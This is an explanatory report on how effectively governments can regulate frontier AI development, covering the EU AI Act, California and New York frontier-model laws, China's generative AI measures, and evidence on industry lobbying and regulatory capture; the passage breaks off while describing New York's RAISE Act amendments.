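# How Effectively Can Governments Regulate AI Development? Lobbying, Competition and Open Components

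## What does it take for a regulator to shape AI development?

AI regulation consists of the laws and official supervision through which governments try to influence how companies build, release and use artificial intelligence. The European Union, China and the US states of California and New York all have laws that apply to the most general and capable AI models. The oldest of these laws took effect in August 2023, and the newest takes effect in January 2027.

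Much of the current concern is about AI agents, which are AI models connected to software tools so that they can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as searching a company's files or writing and running a program. The most capable agents use models from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Regulators who want to influence these companies face three pressures. The companies lobby over the rules. They also compete with one another, while governments worry that their own firms will fall behind foreign ones. And anyone can download capable models for free, along with the software that turns a model into an agent, so some of what a rule targets may be outside any company's control.

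### Effectiveness as a chain

A rule must meet five conditions to shape AI development. A legislature or agency must adopt it, and it must cover the actors who matter. Those actors must comply, willingly or because an authority makes them, and complying must change what they build. Finally, the regulated activity must not simply move to a place, actor or technique that the rule does not cover, a problem called displacement.

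Once the rule is on the books, the other four links form a simple product:

effectiveness = coverage × compliance × change in behaviour × (1 − displacement)

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that the rule legally reaches, and compliance is the share of covered activity in which people follow the rule. Change in behaviour is how much following the rule differs from what they would have done anyway. Displacement is the share of that change that activity elsewhere cancels out.

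Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 100 development projects carry the risk that worries lawmakers, and that a rule covers 80 of them. If 70% of those comply, 56 remain. If compliance makes a real difference in half of these, the rule has altered 28 projects. If 30% of that gain is then lost because developers or customers switch to something outside the rule, the result is 19.6 projects out of 100 (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.2). The rule achieves about a fifth of what lawmakers wanted, even though none of the four figures looks like a failure. Perfect enforcement would raise the result only to 28 projects, while a rule that made a real difference in every project that complied would raise it to about 39.

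Change in behaviour is also the easiest factor to overlook, because a company can fully comply with a rule by carrying on as before. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, requires large developers to publish a document on how they manage catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, includes the legislature's finding that the major developers had already adopted such documents voluntarily. The legislature also found that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient, so the law could still change some conduct, and a legal duty makes a practice harder to drop later. Even so, counting published documents would overstate the law's effect.

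Lawmakers can also change a law after adopting it. The EU's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sift job applicants, became law in 2024 and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law nicknamed the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Some companies may prepare early, but nobody can breach these duties until they apply.

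The formula is only an aid to thinking, and its factors are not independent. A stricter rule may change more behaviour among the companies that obey it but drive more of the others away. A rule aimed at five large firms is easier to police than one aimed at five thousand, so low coverage can go together with high compliance. The formula also counts every project equally, so a rule with 80% coverage could still miss the developer building the most dangerous system.

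### How an agent gets built

How well a rule does on these factors depends a good deal on which stage of an agent's development it targets. Regulators look for a point of control, meaning an actor or resource that they can reach and that developers or users cannot easily do without. Control is easier when there are few such actors, and when the resource is a physical object rather than a file, which can be copied at almost no cost.

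Many policy proposals for regulating AI start with chips. Samar Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, explains why in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Computing power is detectable, because training needs large installations that draw a great deal of electricity; excludable, because states can restrict access to advanced chips; and quantifiable, because arithmetic operations can be counted. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to regulate in these ways. There are also few suppliers. The research group Epoch AI tracks the chips of just five companies (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon) in its data on who owns the world's AI hardware. This approach relies on chip manufacturing being concentrated, and Ansari warns that the concentration will not last indefinitely.

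Chips go into data centres, which are also physical and nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though the underlying data do not cover every owner. A data centre stays in one place, but its customers can be far away because they rent the machines over a network. The operator still knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, because it bills for them.

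The next step is training, in which the developer feeds a very large body of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, written as a power of ten, so 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Few organisations can pay for training on that scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top frontier developers, and an older Epoch AI count found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10^25 operations or more. Several laws therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Officials start from the figure the developer reports, and Ansari's comparison of the EU, the US and the UK found no independent technical means of checking it.

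Training requires physical hardware, but it produces a digital file of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. As long as the developer keeps that file on its own servers and sells access to the model, only one company holds it, and a regulator knows which company to contact. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. After such a release, any number of people can hold copies, and the developer cannot take them back. Anyone with a copy can also change how the model behaves by training it a little further on new data, which is known as fine-tuning.

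A model on its own only produces outputs. A tool library is published code that turns a model into an agent by connecting it to files, browsers, programs and online services. The library gives the model a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to use one, the library carries out the request and returns the result, and the model selects the next step. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A second paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), argues that a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent this way, and that "the capability resides in the scaffolding as much as the model". A large company, a group of volunteers or one programmer with a laptop can write a tool library. None of the four legal regimes described below has a register of these developers, and their code is as easy to copy as weights are.

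A company then combines a model, some tools and an interface into a product. In China, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a national filing by 31 October 2026, and another 955 applications that draw on a model already on file had registered with local offices, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These figures cover only one country, and its filing duty applies only to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. If a product runs on its maker's servers, an authority can order the maker to switch it off. Software on a customer's own device is harder to recall, and three of the 133 services that completed the national filing in September and October run on the user's phone.

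Users come last and are by far the most numerous. Rules at this stage control conduct, and supervising it soon raises privacy problems. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries intrudes on people in a way that monitoring training runs does not. The stages can also merge, because someone who downloads open weights and a tool library and runs both at home is the maker, operator and user of an agent at once, with no company in between for a regulator to instruct.

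### Rules on development and rules on use

Governments can regulate how a model is developed or what people do with the finished model. Development rules may depend on how much compute the developer used, and may require certain tests or documents before release. Rules on use cover activities such as screening job applicants or offering a chatbot to the public. Development rules have the advantage that there are few actors at the early stages and they are visible, but these rules settle a model's legal status before anyone knows what others will build with it.

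Ansari raises this point against compute thresholds in particular. The threshold regimes in that survey all attach duties to training and none to inference, the running of a finished model. But a developer can get better results from a model after training by letting it compute for longer on each question, or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. Ansari thinks thresholds are still useful for a first sorting of models but are not enough on their own. Rules on use can cover what thresholds miss, but regulators would then have to deal with thousands of companies or millions of people.

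EU law distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model plus further components such as a user interface, and sets duties for each. The European Commission says in its FAQ that agents are not a separate legal category. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as a system, so both sets of duties apply.

### Four laws that recur

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest of the four. It bans some practices outright, sets duties for high-risk systems, and since 2 August 2025 has placed obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats training compute above 10^23 operations as a sign that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must keep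 technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. *Article 55*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy, also requires providers of systemic-risk models to test and secure them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. The Commission's powers to inspect and fine date from 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports that they extend to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters.

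California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The text in AGORA does not require developers to obtain a licence, meaning an authority's approval, before training or releasing a model.

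New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also forbids large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must name the company's main owners and a contact person, and the developer does not have to wait for approval after filing it. The act exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research.

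China's Interim Measures on generative AI have applied since 15 August 2023 and contain no compute threshold. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers must keep prohibited content out of their outputs, label generated images and video, and use training data from lawful sources, so the Measures also affect how models are developed. Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. The Measures gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents, and Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, describes later rules on AI ethics,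 agents and human-like chatbots as an attempt to close such gaps.

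## How can companies turn regulation to their own ends?

Companies can influence every step between a rule's adoption and its effect. An exemption lowers coverage, a small enforcement budget lowers compliance, and a duty that requires only what the largest developers already do changes little behaviour. Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture when regulation ends up benefiting the regulated industry and harming the public.

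### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of citizens

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He thought an industry would usually prefer limits on new competitors to a subsidy, because it would have to share a subsidy with every firm that entered the market. US limits on oil imports fitted this account. Stigler estimated that they cost consumers $5 billion a year, and that the industry would have been just as satisfied with half that amount in cash.

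Most voters lose from such a policy, but they elect representatives to decide on hundreds of policies at once, and learning about any single one takes time. The industry knows what it wants and can offer a political party votes and money.

Suppose, with invented figures, that five AI developers want an exemption from a safety-testing duty. The exemption would save each of them $40 million a year, or $200 million in total. It would cost the public $300 million a year in added harm, or $3 for each of 100 million citizens, so the country would be $100 million a year worse off. A campaign for the exemption costs $10 million, so any one of the firms could pay for all of it and still come out $30 million ahead in the first year. The citizens could match that sum with ten cents each, but most of them would have to spend more than $3 worth of time to find out about the exemption. And a citizen who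 pays nothing benefits just as much if the others defeat it, which economists call the free-rider problem. The firms face that problem too, but with only five of them, they can easily see who has not paid.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the trains, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Limits were looser in states where rail journeys were longer and trucks were less of a threat. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and lawyers, gave much weaker results, and more than half of the relationships were not statistically significant.

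In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, Peltzman (1976) formalized Stigler's argument and found a limit on what the winners can take. An industry that gains more at others' expense provokes more opposition and must spend more to quiet it. If the five developers asked for something ten times as costly to the public, each citizen would stand to lose $30, and consumer groups and large business customers might decide it was worth fighting. The developers may therefore do best by asking for less than they could conceivably get.

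Peltzman later added a second reservation in an essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. Stigler's theory does not explain well why industries often resist a new regulator. It better explains how they influence the regulator afterwards. Even a strong lobby can lose. In 1971 Peltzman was on a White House staff committee that wanted more competition in trucking and rail freight. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, blocked the plan because truckers and their union had frightened members of Congress. Ford revived it as president. Inflation and railway bankruptcies had made the old system too expensive to keep, and by about 1980 every item on the committee's list was law.

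### What it takes to show capture

A company that gains from a rule has a motive for influencing it, but that does not prove that it did so. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists often treat one as the other. They define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, turns "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should then do three things:

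- state what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that someone could show them to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for this move, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

A draft law might cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and lawmakers might raise that threshold to 10^26 after several meetings with developers. The meetings alone would prove little. To show regulatory capture, a critic would have to explain which models the law ought to cover, show that the higher threshold leaves some of them out, and find evidence that the developers asked for the change and that lawmakers made it at least partly for that reason. If lawmakers raised the threshold only because the regulator had too few staff to supervise so many models, the case for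 capture fails, even if the change pleases the developers.

The public interest is the hardest of these to identify. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket, an online publication, that it can be inferred from the statutes a legislature has passed. That works when an agency strays from its statute, but it helps less with AI, where much of the argument is still about what the statutes should say.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a rule would have been worth $1 billion a year to the public, and lobbying cuts this to $600 million. They would call this weak capture, and repealing the rule would lose the remaining $600 million. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Stigler's followers often recommended deregulation as soon as they found capture, which in the weak case leaves the public worse off.

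### The channels of influence

Much of the influence on AI policy happens in private, so researchers have to ask people who have watched it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former US congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the EU and the UK. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels of influence, invited additions, and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy. The resulting counts reflect the concerns of informed outsiders, partly prompted by the table. They do not measure how often each channel changed a rule, and the sample was small and not random.

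Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies do this through workshops, presentations, voluntary commitments and arguments, such as the claim that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. These affect which problems officials think need a rule and which solution they start from. One European interviewee thought the period before a draft exists might be the most important, because it fixes what the law will look like. Another interviewee complained that the focus on generated text and images had drawn attention away from police and military uses. Voluntary commitments can also become a template for law, as the developers' safety frameworks did for California's SB 53. That may be sensible, but it means lawmakers started from the companies' own idea of good practice.

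In direct lobbying, which Wei and colleagues call advocacy, company representatives talk to the people writing the rule in private meetings, at dinners and on panels. It came up in 13 interviews, and it mostly aims to change the rule's wording. Interviewees described attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act and to raise its compute threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Companies also work through trade associations, which can make one position look like the view of the whole industry even if the largest members have the most say. By one count that Wei and colleagues cite, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, though a large number of lobbyists can still fail. Companies can also donate to politicians, but interviewees treated donations as important at the time in only four interviews.

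A third channel is expertise that the state lacks. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, the conditions that make capture more likely include fast innovation, concentrated resources and a gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, and AI has all three. A company that knows more than the regulator can choose what to tell it. Interviewees gave the example of OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and said companies promoted favourable examples of responsible use. A regulator that cannot check what it hears may set a requirement at the level the company calls feasible. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details because they have better figures, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

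This advantage does not show up in the sources that businesses cite when US agencies invite written comments on AI. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the citations in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposals and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to regulatory capture. The count leaves out unpublished facts that a company states without a citation, as well as anything it says in a meeting. It also doesn't show whose comments agencies acted on, and earlier research on that is divided. Some studies that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses had an outsized influence on final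 rules. Another, of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found that about two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it changed nothing in the binding text.

People also move between government and industry, a practice known as the revolving door. A company that hires a former official gains that person's contacts and knowledge of how a law came about. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted it from some duties. Another pointed out that a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, had moved to Microsoft, and that Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum, though this proves nothing about what the forum decided. Companies sometimes also pay for technical staff in congressional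 offices. According to the former staffer, extra technical knowledge makes an office less likely to propose the most extreme regulation, which could mean either better rules or weaker ones. The interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in early 2024, and some expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret.

Companies can also influence regulation more slowly, by funding research. They provide grants, professorships and access to large computers that universities cannot afford, and academia came up as a route of influence in ten interviews. Companies can support researchers who already agree with them, so they need not tell anyone what to conclude. Scholars who depend on a company's computers also tend to study questions useful to that company. When lawmakers later look for evidence, they find more of it on those questions than on others.

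Technical standards come last in the regulatory process and get little public attention. A law may say only that a system must be "robust" or "adequately tested", and a standards body then decides which tests count. Companies influence these decisions mainly by sending engineers to committee after committee. Most civil society groups can't afford to do this, so the details may end up suiting the companies. One interviewee also suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the work of AI standards bodies. Until a standard exists, it is harder to say what the law requires.

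Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but many were uneasy about how much influence it had. They named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but interviewees agreed little on the other goals, which makes it hard to state the public interest as Carpenter and Moss require.

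### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to draw up a fuller list. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports. From these discussions and earlier research, the team identified 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The team then applied the list to 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Influence over knowledge and debate and evasion of the law were the most common categories, and the most frequent argument against regulation was that it stifles innovation.

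Of the 100 articles, the researchers drew 25 at random from their own collection of articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%. Because the two sets differ so much, the totals depend heavily on which articles were included.

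The labels also depended on judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any labels they could not agree on. This was reasonable, but another team might well end up with different numbers. Some of the mechanisms would also not count as capture under the stricter test, because a company that ignores copyright or privacy law breaks a rule without necessarily changing one.

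Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. News coverage could not answer that question anyway. Newspapers may never report a quiet meeting that removes a clause, yet run a dozen stories about a noisy campaign that fails, and nobody has counted all the attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated. The Reuters articles from early 2025 contained about three mechanisms each, compared with about two in the earlier periods. Companies may have been trying harder, or reporters may have become more interested. The list of mechanisms is most useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

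### Weaker rules, or rules that hurt rivals

Stigler focused mainly on industries that obtain rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss describe the opposite, corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. One method is preemption, where federal authority overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two US banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss suspect that firms find it easier to unite behind weaker rules, which save all of them money, than behind a barrier that helps some and hurts others.

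The interviews suggest the same about AI. Most interviewees feared weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three doubted that this was happening, because AI products were not yet a commercial success. That was in early 2024, and the reason gets weaker as sales grow. Another thought that legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. This may be true for companies that want to train frontier models, but it hardly applies to a small firm that adapts somebody else's model.

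Even a useful rule can hurt small firms, because many compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. Paperwork that costs $2 million a year takes 20% of revenue at a company with $10 million in sales, but 0.02% at one with $10 billion. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from Peltzman: large companies can far more easily afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and the US banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. A large AI developer might therefore welcome a rule that requires what it already does, since its own costs would barely change while its competitors had to catch up. The former congressional staffer gave this as one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. California's law avoids part of the problem by exempting developers with smaller revenues from its heaviest duties. Critics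 also say that licensing protects established companies.

These two forms call for different remedies. Repealing a rule that companies have hollowed out gives them what they wanted, while tightening a rule that mainly keeps competitors out could make things worse. Choosing a remedy therefore requires knowing whether the industry pushed for looser or stricter rules, not just that it got its way.

### Why regulators still need the companies

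Regulators could not write workable AI rules without hearing from developers, who are often the only ones who know how they trained a model, which tests they ran and what a safeguard would cost. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. But those with useful knowledge also tend to promote their own interests. The former staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. They gave Congress real help but also made points that suited their employer.

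A rule is not bad just because a company lobbied for it. A company may want safety testing because it expects to pass, because it fears that a competitor's accident would damage the whole industry, or because its managers think the risk is serious. Its motives are a reason to read the rule closely, but the rule should be judged by what it does. The same applies to rules that companies oppose. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, and these groups have their own reasons to lobby a central AI regulator. Accusations of capture can also be a form of lobbying, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that make them.

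Wei and colleagues recommend that governments build up their own technical staff, that academic research get independent funding, and that civil society groups have access from the earliest stage of drafting. Officials could then check what developers tell them against other sources, whereas shutting companies out would leave officials knowing less.

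## What has lobbying changed in AI laws so far?

Public drafts of a law from before and after companies asked for changes can show that a clause moved towards what a company wanted, but not why. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were each revised in this way, and companies got part of what they asked for in each.

### The EU's dispute over foundation models

The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use and set no separate duties for the large models on which AI products are built. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the law was still being negotiated. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that put duties on every provider of a "foundation model", then the usual term for what the final law calls a general-purpose AI model. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety,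 fundamental rights and democracy, and to register their models in an EU database.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed statutory duties and proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. The developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had been arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

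The December 2023 deal gave the three governments some of what they wanted. Every provider kept some duties, such as documentation, but the deal considerably narrowed the duty to assess and reduce risks, limiting it to models with "systemic risk". The three governments lost on their main demand, since the duties are binding and carry fines.

Lobbying is only part of the explanation. Paris and Berlin wanted domestic AI companies that could compete with American ones, and they might have resisted even without lobbying. Negotiators had also been discussing a tiered system since October, before the joint paper. There is a sensible argument for such a system, because tests designed for a frontier developer would be a heavy burden on a small laboratory whose model raises no concerns.

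Another late change lets a provider decide for itself that its system is not high-risk, even if the system is used in a field that the law lists as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), an analysis by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, describes this as a controversial win for large technology companies. In return, providers that claimed the exemption had to enter their systems in a public database, so that outsiders could at least see who they were.

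### The Code of Practice

The Act left the details of the duties for general-purpose models to a Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but doing so gives providers a straightforward way to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote several drafts between late 2024 and July 2025, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on them.

The second draft required every provider of a systemic-risk model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for possible consideration. Civil society groups saw the change as a concession to developers, who had complained that the drafts went further than the Act. But the drafters also had a legal reason for the change, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and weak models can discriminate too.

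The developers also had support from the US Mission to the EU, which formally lobbied against the adoption of the code, according to Verdict (2025). The Commission published it anyway in July 2025, about two months late. Most large developers signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

### The Digital Omnibus

In the same month, the heads of 46 European companies asked the Commission to suspend major parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission publicly ruled out any pause, but on 19 November 2025 it proposed pausing the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

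Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with position papers from technology companies and their associations, and found close matches on nearly every point. The comparison is useful, but it mostly leaves out demands that the Commission refused, because the two groups started from clauses that had changed and looked for lobbyists who had wanted the changes. Meta, for example, had asked for a pause in the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act, but the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. The analysis also dates from January 2026, before Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, reached a deal on 7 May. The final law differs from the proposal.

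| What industry asked for | Who asked | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| Delay high-risk duties until at least 12 months after standards or guidance exist | DIGITALEUROPE and CCIA, two technology industry associations | Delay to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products |
| End public registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | DIGITALEUROPE and Dot Europe, another association | Registration stays |
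| Allow sensitive personal data for detecting bias in all AI systems | Google and others | Allowed where strictly necessary, with safeguards |
| Take machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules | VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, and DIGITALEUROPE | Machinery moves out |
| End the overlap with the law on medical devices | DIGITALEUROPE | Devices stay in, though the Commission may later reduce duplication |

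The registration duty shows why the final text matters. The Commission proposed deleting it, as the industry wanted, but the co-legislators put it back, as the Council of the EU notes in its timeline of the law. Campaigners who judged the Omnibus by the proposal would have counted the deletion as a lobbying success.

The Commission gave a different reason for the delay, saying that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanatory memorandum to this effect, and the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that many standards and guidelines were still unfinished when the Omnibus took effect in July 2026. Enforcing undefined duties would have been hard on both companies and regulators. The Commission had wanted a flexible date that depended on when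 the standards were ready. Parliament's committees rejected this as too uncertain and voted 101 to 9 for fixed dates, so support for some delay went far beyond the companies' closest allies. Lobbying may still have contributed to the late standards if companies slowed down the standards bodies, as one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected.

The case for industry influence is stronger on machinery. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states refused on 23 April 2026 to weaken the rules on AI in industrial products. By then, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had promised company leaders that he would try to exempt such products where possible, according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. After the refusal, shortly before the last round of talks, the chief executives of Ericsson, SAP, Siemens and other companies warned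 against over-regulation, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. The member states accepted the change for machinery two weeks after they had refused it.

Machinery makers will now follow the EU's Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that this will save a typical smaller manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. The association says the change reflects a proposal it made with more than 50 other associations in a joint letter, adding, "This is what happens when legislators listen to industry". It has an interest in telling its members that its work succeeded, but the proposal was specific, was written before the deal, and matches the final text. VDMA had said in its own position paper that it would rather keep the original AI Act than accept a halfway solution.

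The winners from the deal were largely European manufacturers. CCIA, whose members include the biggest American technology companies, called the delay the "bare minimum" and the deal a missed opportunity. The amending law also added some obligations. It bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, and gives the AI Office wider powers.

A delay can also have permanent effects. The AI Act does not apply retroactively, so a high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties start has to comply only if its maker later changes it significantly, or by the end of 2030 if it is meant for public authorities. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cites an example from Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 may stay outside the law indefinitely, while the old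 timetable would have covered any tool launched after 2 August 2026. The Omnibus thus extended the exemption to stand-alone products launched during a further 16 months, and gave companies a reason to launch early.

### What companies spend in Brussels

The digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The largest companies account for much less than that, although Verdict attributes the whole €151 million to "Big Tech". *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, puts combined spending by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million in 2025. Both figures cover lobbying on all digital legislation, including privacy and competition law, and nobody has separated out the spending on AI.

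Access may matter more than the totals. Soares cites another analysis by the two campaign groups, which found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business and 16% with non-governmental organisations. A campaigner told Soares that all but one of the 11 or 12 participants at one consultation on AI policy came from industry. The groups also describe a consultation where the organisers used an electronic poll to ask which provisions were unnecessarily burdensome for industry. Because that question is based on the premise that some rules should go, companies at such a meeting have little need to lobby.

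### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required much more of developers than SB 53 does. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

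Companies influenced the bill before it passed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked for changes in July 2024, and lawmakers made several of them. They dropped a planned new state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi.

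Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. This explanation fits poorly with his signing of SB 53 a year later, since that law also selects models by size, with the same compute threshold. The two differ mainly in what developers must do. SB 53 drops the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the yearly audits, and relies instead on published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

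After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened an expert group, which recommended in June 2025 that the state concentrate on transparency. SB 53 largely followed the group's report. The group also saw value in outside checks on developers, and a draft of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the other large developers fought it far less than they had fought SB 1047. Lobbying probably helped to defeat the first bill, and lawmakers also learned from it what they could pass the second time.

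### New York's amendments

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Industry groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. In December, Hochul agreed to sign the act only after the legislature's leaders accepted a rewrite based on California's law.

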